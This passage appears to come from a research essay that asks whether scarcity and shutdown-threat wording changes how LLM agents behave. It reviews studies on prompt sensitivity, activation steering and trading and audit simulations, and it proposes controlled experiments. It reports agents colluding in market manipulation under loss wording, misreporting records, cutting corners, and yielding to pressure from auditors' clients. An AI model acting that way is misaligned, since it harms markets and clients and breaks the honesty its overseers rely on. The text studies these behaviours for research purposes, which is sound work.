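The effects of loss and blame on trading are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 and p = 0.0003), but they may be specific to this model. In five episodes per version, wording had no clear effect on Ministral 3 14B, which complied with 27% of neutral requests and between 13% and 33% of the others.

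The last column, which covers the scored requests, looks like neglect, since the agent never mentioned under loss wording that they were improper. To test whether it could still recognize this, Margolin went back to the point just before each decision and asked whether the request was market manipulation. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 26.8% after a neutral request and 11.6% to 14.6% after the other four. This is better evidence of reduced recognition than the missing mentions of harm in MemeEconomy, because Margolin asked the question with the pressure still in the context.

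Reduced recognition does not explain the collusion, though. Gain wording lowered the probability to 14.6%, about as much as loss wording did, but did not clearly make the agent collude. The average probability was also nearly the same before trades that went along with UBS (16.2%) and before those that did not (15.7%).

Another part of the study tested something closer to scarcity, using a memo in which management told the agent that its desk had lost $4 million and would close after another loss. Agents that received this memo traded 349,000 ounces a day before the first chat, about 19 times as much as those with a neutral memo. But they went along with none of the 30 scored requests to collude, which had neutral wording.

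Trading rose even when the memo described no shortage. A memo reporting profits and promising expansion raised it twelvefold, and one praising the agent raised it tenfold. Agents in every condition lost money on all the later trading days, so trading more did not make them profitable. With five episodes per memo, Margolin could detect the jump in volume but could easily have missed a modest change in collusion.

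### Adding the state without the words

The simplest account is that the loss wording puts the model into an internal state, and that state makes it collude. If that is right, adding the state to an agent that reads neutral wording should make it collude more, and subtracting the state from an agent that reads the loss wording should make it collude less.

In a test planned in advance, Margolin took the difference between the model's activations after a request worded in terms of losses and after a neutral request at the same moment. The prediction was that adding this difference would make a collusive order more likely and subtracting it would make one less likely. Instead, adding it lowered the probability of a collusive order by 6.4 points compared with random directions, and subtracting it raised the probability by 9.2 points.

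A later experiment produced a stronger reversal, using states that Margolin took from four-page lists of emotional phrases, such as "We lost everything" for loss, rather than from UBS's wording. The directions of these states were almost unrelated to those of the states UBS's messages produced, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction. Margolin added each state either throughout five episodes or only at a single direct request to sell through a client's stop order.

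| State added | Whole episodes: refused in words | Whole episodes: traded as UBS wanted | Single request: sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Random direction | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Loss | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Blame | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Gain | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Credit | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 10 |

Under the loss and blame states, the agent refused all 60 requests and called them collusion, manipulation or a crime. But the same two states made it comply nine times out of ten when they were present for only one request. The states therefore have no fixed effect on collusion, and knowing that an agent is in a "loss" state is not enough to predict what it will do.

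Accumulated context may account for some of the difference. In the whole episodes, the agent kept rereading its own earlier refusals. Margolin also replayed decisions from the first part of the study with different combinations of earlier conversation and latest request. When both were neutral, the probability of a collusive order was 18.3%. Pressure or promises only in the latest request raised it to between 24.6% and 29.7%, while the same wording only in the earlier conversation raised it to an average of 40.7%. Most of the effect therefore came from earlier text that was still in the context, which is where a model's closest equivalent to a preoccupation would be.

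Similar states also accompanied different behavior. In an early layer, management's talk of losses and UBS's talk of losses shifted the model's activations in similar directions (cosine 0.59). But management's made the agent trade more and UBS's made it collude, so what the two messages had in common did not determine what the agent did. By a late layer, the shifts pointed away from each other (cosine −0.52).

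None of this rules out an internal cause. Margolin may have picked the wrong layer or an incomplete direction, and a state added by hand may not work like one that arises as the model reads. Adding random directions of the same size sometimes moved the probability of a collusive order by as much as 20 points, so the intervention itself is disruptive. In the tests on whole episodes, Margolin chose the layer after looking at results from many layers and added the states at twice their natural strength.

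The six requests in each episode also share a history, so 30 requests from five episodes provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones. The refusals were too uniform for chance to be a plausible explanation. But the drop in trades from 4 of 30 with no state to 2 of 60 under loss and blame could easily be chance (p = 0.29), as could the rise to 10 of 30 under gain (p = 0.13). The single-request result is very strong, but it comes from one moment in one episode. Overall, the study is good evidence against the simple chain in this model but weak evidence for any particular replacement.

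### What would show narrowing

An internal state carries tunneling only if it reduces how much the model uses the parts of its context that lie outside the goal. *Breaking Bad* does not test this. The contradiction that Qwen kept detecting was part of the task it was failing, so scarcity theory would predict that Qwen would detect it. The stable test scores are relevant to the bandwidth tax, but they come from separate tests with no failing task in the context.

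A researcher could run the missing test in the toy shop, using two versions of the lease, with and without contradictory dates, and two versions of an email, with and without a report of a loose magnet. If the agent is using this information, its actions will differ between the versions. The researcher would then keep all the text calm, add the "desperate" direction at the strength a real shutdown warning produces, and see whether those differences shrink. Adding a random direction of the same size instead would show how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone.

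The reverse test would leave the warning in the prompt and subtract the direction. If the state causes the neglect, the agent should respond to the magnet and the dates again. As in the test suggested for MemeEconomy, the researcher should also ask the agent about the magnet report, in case desperation changed only what it was willing to do.

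## What does the scarcity analogy predict that prompt sensitivity does not?

Prompt sensitivity predicts that a shutdown warning will change a model's output, but usually not how, so a change alone is not evidence of scarcity. The analogy is useful only if it predicts a pattern that rival explanations do not. Scarcity theory suggests six such predictions, and researchers have not clearly confirmed any of them.

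### How much wording alone can do

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and math questions for 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several Qwen models. They discarded near copies and any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but up to 23% of questions received a different grade after rewording.

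These changes sometimes added up to a net loss. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The models may have seen the original problems in training, or the paraphrases may have been slightly harder to read. Either way, a researcher who rewrites a familiar task to include a threat and compares it with the original could record a loss of several points that the threat did not cause.

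Running the same prompt many times does not reveal this variation. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared this randomness with the effect of rewording for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than randomness did. On one set of factual questions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

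Some of the largest prompt effects in older research came from how answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when software scored the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct.

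That is strong evidence about averages, but individual answers still varied. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers from six benchmarks, the verdict on 27% of the questions changed at least once across the 12 templates. Using a model as the judge also adds a prompt whose wording can matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no feature of judges' instructions, such as length or sentence structure, that reliably made different judges agree more.

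Averaging over many questions removes much of the noise from prompt wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision problems with their paraphrases and found no reliable shift in four models' average choices. A researcher who tests the toy shop agent on a single lease can't average out the noise this way.

Agents with loosely defined jobs can be much more sensitive to prompt wording. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents the files of a public service, such as a hospital's staffing records, and let them decide what to do. Llama-3.1-8B created a file or set itself a task in 17 of 40 runs when the prompt was "No task has been assigned to you," and in 32 of 40 when it was "There is currently no task for you to complete." In one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60%, 0% or 100% of runs, depending on the wording.

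Rewording changed the amount of work these two models produced more than the kind. Llama's files were generic under every rewording, and Qwen's drew on the records. Both models are small, but the problem persists in newer and larger ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models and concluded that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, and that agents were still brittle to rewording.

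Prompt sensitivity also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality but only 4% of the variation in fluency. An estimate of wording noise in the toy shop's sales would therefore be a poor guide to the noise in its lease checks.

### Six predictions

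The table sets out what the scarcity analogy predicts, whether each rival explanation predicts the same thing, and how the evidence stands.

| Prediction | Incentive explanation | Imitation of people | Prompt sensitivity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus gain | Yes | Yes, in a determined character | No set direction | Contradicted for token budgets, unclear elsewhere |
| Neglect of useful free information | No | Yes, in a panicked character | No set direction | Untested |
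| Cost on a later unrelated task | Not if the task pays equally in every condition | Yes, in a panicked character | Same cost after neutral text | Untested |
| Effect grows with the shortage | Yes, while the target is within reach | Probably | No steady trend | Contradicted in one study |
| Same effect for money, time and tokens | Only where the payoffs match | Only where the stories are alike | No | Untested |
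| Relief when the shortage ends | Yes | Probably | No | Untested |

The **focus gain** is weak evidence about mechanism, because an agent that follows its incentives will also work harder on sales. It is still worth measuring, because its absence would count against the analogy. Nabi and colleagues found no gain when they told an agent its token budget, compared with an unrelated sentence of the same length. *The Energy Society* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a simulation in which agents spend energy and earn it by doing jobs. Halving the number of jobs on offer, from 12 to 6 a round, shortened the larger models' active time on average. But two agents became more efficient in the cooperative version, taking on more hard jobs and spending less energy on deciding. As the paper points out, a shorter list is also easier to choose from. Cutting the agents' starting energy without changing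 the list would separate this effect from that of scarcity.

**Neglect of useful information already in context** is the best test for distinguishing tunneling from the incentive explanation. Suppose an email in the toy shop agent's context reports that the shop's clock is set to the wrong time zone, so new listings appear at three in the morning. Fixing the clock would take almost no effort and would raise sales. An agent that is only trying to hit its target should fix it, whereas a tunneling agent might pass over the email because it doesn't mention money.

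The researcher would have to decide beforehand that such emails lie outside the tunnel. The human precedent is also weak, because the advantage rich players got from seeing the next trivia question mostly disappeared when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment. In the commerce simulation, agents misreported records they had read, though not clearly more often when stock was low.

The bandwidth tax itself would appear as **worse performance on a later unrelated task**. To rule out incentives as the cause, the agent must have the same amount to gain or lose from the lease check in every condition. The comparison text must also be as long as the warning. The closest evidence comes from experiments that used short fearful sentences but did not threaten the model.

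The scarcity analogy predicts more neglect as the shortage grows, and testing for this is the cleanest way to distinguish it from prompt sensitivity. Each prompt gives a sales target of $5,000 and reports sales so far of $4,500, $3,500, $2,500 or $1,500, with every other word unchanged. Changing a few digits might still shift the agent's behavior, but across many wordings, prompt sensitivity alone should not produce steadily more neglect as sales fall.

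The incentive explanation also predicts a trend, but its prediction differs once the target is out of reach. An agent guided only by incentives then has nothing to gain from further sales and may go back to forwarding complaints, whereas a preoccupied agent should neglect them most at that point. In MemeEconomy, agents with below-median karma chose harmful memes no more often than the others, which counts against any such trend. But the study did not randomly assign agents to be behind, and it measured misconduct, not neglect.

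Scarcity theory holds that people react in much the same way to a lack of money, time or anything else, so the analogy predicts that a model's response should also be **the same for money, time and tokens**. The results so far look inconsistent, since threats of elimination change agents' choices while plainly stated token limits hardly matter. But these results come from different models doing different tasks, so they don't test the prediction.

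**Relief when the shortage ends** would show whether the agent responds to the shortage or to the words describing it. Halfway through the run, the agent receives a message that a large order has taken the shop past its target, while the alarming shutdown warning stays in the context. If the agent was responding to the shortage, it should start forwarding complaints again. If the warning's wording was drawing its attention, the wording should keep drawing it. A message of the same length about something else would show whether any new message has this effect. The nearest evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped cutting corners when its context appeared larger, but that case involved no alarming text.

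No single result would settle the question. Prompt sensitivity might explain one missed email but not a steady trend, which incentives can explain. Incentives can also explain relief, but not why an agent ignores useful information.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would put four kinds of text in the toy shop's prompt, all the same length.

In the scarcity text, the agent's chance of staying on rises by one percentage point for every $50 in sales. The shop has sold $1,900 worth of toys, which gives the agent a 38% chance, and it would need $5,000 in sales to be certain of staying. The neutral text describes the shop's history and contains as many numbers. A third text is as alarming as the first but involves no shortage. It could, for example, warn of a violent storm in another country and require nothing from the agent. It can't be a demand for fast work, because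 that would make time scarce.

The last text offers equal incentives without a shortage. The shop is certain to stay open. The agent's chance of running a second shop is also 38%, and every $50 in sales adds one percentage point. A model may not give these two prizes the same weight. A researcher could check by offering the agent a side job that takes time away from sales and comparing the lowest pay it accepts under each text.

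With invented numbers for the share of leases the agent checks correctly, the explanations predict the following results.

| Explanation | Neutral | Alarm only | Incentive only | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sensitivity, averaged over wordings | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Response to alarming words | 70% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Incentive explanation | 70% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Scarcity analogy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% |

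The incentive row assumes that the agent can gain something by skimping on the lease, such as more time for sales. If the researcher has removed that gain, the incentive explanation predicts 70% throughout.

Imitation would probably give the same results as scarcity. To tell them apart, the researcher could describe the agent as unshakably calm in half the runs and give it an equally long but irrelevant description in the other half. The calm description should shrink the drop in performance if the model is imitating how people react to scarcity, but matter much less if alarming news about money uses up a fixed capacity. The test is imperfect because the calm description might also change what the model attends to.

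The same runs can include the magnet complaint and the email about the clock, as long as half the runs leave them out for comparison.

### How many wordings are enough

Suppose the agent checks 70% of leases correctly after the neutral text and 62% after the scarcity text. Suppose also that rewording either text, without changing its meaning, moves the success rate with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the researcher writes each text only once, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

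√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points

Even if scarcity had no effect, two randomly chosen wordings would differ by at least the observed 8 points about a third of the time.

With 20 wordings of each text, the standard error of the gap falls to

√(6²/20 + 6²/20) ≈ 1.9 points

The same 8-point gap is now more than four standard errors from zero, so wording is no longer a plausible explanation for it.

This calculation assumes that the researcher runs each wording often enough to know its true success rate. In practice, chance also affects the individual runs. With *k* wordings per text, *m* runs of each, success rates p₁ and p₂, and a standard deviation σ between wordings, the standard error is

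√[2σ²/k + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(km)]

where all the rates and σ are fractions, so 6 points is 0.06. More runs shrink only the second term. The table shows what a researcher gets from 1,000 runs of each text.

| Wordings of each text | Runs per wording | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |

Running one wording a thousand times measures the effect of that wording very precisely but shows almost nothing about scarcity. For the same number of runs, it is better to test more wordings and repeat each one less.

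The researcher can also reduce the standard error by pairing the texts, writing 20 versions of the whole prompt and swapping only the critical paragraph in each. Anything odd about the rest of a prompt then affects both conditions alike. If half the variance between wordings comes from the shared parts, the standard error falls from 1.9 points to 1.3.

The 6-point figure is an assumption and could be far off. Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of about one point or less for most models on the science test when a model judged the answers. In *Read and Ignore*, two sentences with almost the same meaning produced rates 37 points apart. A pilot with a dozen wordings would give a rough estimate before the main experiment.

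If the effect on models were as small as the best estimate for people, 0.06 standard deviations, the gap would be under 3 points. A researcher would then need about 75 unpaired wordings of each text to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even with unlimited runs. The leases need to vary too, because twenty prompts about one lease support a conclusion only about that lease.

### Two designs to build on

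*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) shows why the neutral text matters. Nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped an auditor estimate account balances for a fictional manufacturer. In each case, the company's figure was $1.1 million below what the audit team expected. Documents supported exactly half of the company's explanation, so the correct estimate was halfway between the two figures.

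After the model gave its estimate, the audit partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief disagreed without offering evidence. In some messages, the partner also mentioned an upcoming round of promotions, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening. Wang compared these hints with sentences of similar length on dull subjects, such as the room for the next team meeting.

The neutral sentences also affected behavior. With no added sentence, Qwen3.8-27B gave in to the partner in 87 of 96 trials (91%). It gave in 42% of the time when the partner mentioned the meeting room and 1% of the time when the partner hinted at a promotion. Compared only with the trials that had no added sentence, the hint appears to cause a drop of about 90 points, but mentioning the room alone produced more than half of that drop.

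Wang also continued every first estimate separately with each of the 15 follow-up messages, so each comparison starts from the same history. Researchers can't do this with people, because a person who has read one follow-up can't return to the state they were in before it. In the toy shop, a researcher could save the agent's context just before the warning arrives and continue it with each of the four texts.

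Each message had only one wording, which is the weakness of the design. This hardly matters for the largest effects. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials when the client hinted at a job, compared with 40 of 742 after the neutral sentence. But the three GPT-6 models gave in to the partner in 4% of trials with the promotion hint and 7% with the neutral sentence. That difference is statistically significant across trials, though it might not appear with a different pair of sentences.

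*Benevolent Dictators?*, a study of generosity, fills this gap. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit separately, with eight versions of each.

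They wrote the instructions by hand because they did not trust a model to produce neutral variations. Faghih and colleagues had a model write theirs and then checked the meaning, which is more practical for hundreds of questions. A researcher who needs only 20 versions of a shutdown warning can write them by hand and keep the level of threat constant.

Most of the models usually split the money evenly, but some were sensitive to details that should not matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" for the currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. A scarcity experiment that changes only a number therefore needs a control in which the number changes but the shortage does not. For example, the control could state the toy shop's sales and target in cents, which makes both figures a hundred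 times larger but leaves the agent just as far behind.

In the study, each model converted its own free-form answers into the final figures, so a model that misreads certain phrasings would appear to have unusual preferences. The toy shop experiment should avoid this flaw.

### Borrowed psychology can point the wrong way

A prediction that holds for people can fail or reverse in models. Career and financial incentives move human auditors' judgment toward the client's position in most studies. Wang's models moved their estimates as requested in 194 of 1,484 trials with a neutral sentence, but in only 52 of 1,484 with a career hint. An obvious hint may have made the request look improper.

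*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that four language models bid too little in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, whereas people usually bid too much. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B underbid by an average of $2.67 on items worth up to $49.

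Zhu and colleagues then gave the bidders a starting sum and described every outcome as a loss from it. The models bid even lower, by $3.44 on average. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and the researchers say a simple application of this idea predicts the opposite. These are older models, and a similar change in framing had no significant effect after correction for the number of tests, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

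The result also shows how flexible such predictions are. Loss aversion predicts higher bids if the bidder dreads losing the item and lower bids if the bidder dreads losing money, so it predicts nothing about the auction until someone specifies which loss applies. Scarcity theory has the same problem until someone specifies what lies inside the tunnel.

In the auctions, changes in the bidders' written plans also did not match changes in their bids. When the prompt included an instruction to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not clearly improve. Bids did improve when the prompt included an explanation that a bid determines whether you win and not what you pay, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the explanation. A researcher in the toy shop should therefore count the complaints the agent forwards rather than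 those it mentions.

The scarcity analogy can still be a good guide to what to test in language models, even though it comes from research on a different kind of mind. The same auction study took most of its ideas from research on why people find such games hard, and several of them worked. When the price rose in steps and the bidder only had to say whether to stay in or leave, Gemma's average error fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and the other three models also improved. In a school-choice game, students rank schools, and the safest course is to rank them honestly. Explaining that a rejection only sends the application on to the next school cut the models' ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

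The human research was a good source of ideas, but it took experiments to find out which ones worked. Prompts to plan several steps ahead, or to think about what other players believe, made the models play worse overall.

The successful changes all made the problem easier by reducing the number of possibilities a player has to compare, which could help almost any player. Loss aversion, by contrast, is a claim about what people care about, which a model may not share. Two kinds of result from one study are weak evidence for a general rule, but the distinction is useful for scarcity. Tho Pesch and colleagues point out that poor players face more decisions about borrowing. That is due to the structure of the game, so it should apply to an agent with an empty account whatever goes on inside it. The claim that a shortage preoccupies the mind is about people, and is the part most likely to fail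 in a model.

Even so, that claim suggests putting a threat about toy sales in a prompt and then checking the agent's work on a lease, an experiment that prompt sensitivity would not suggest. If the work got worse across 20 wordings but not with the neutral text, a developer would have good reason to keep such threats away from agents with other duties, even before anyone knew the mechanism.
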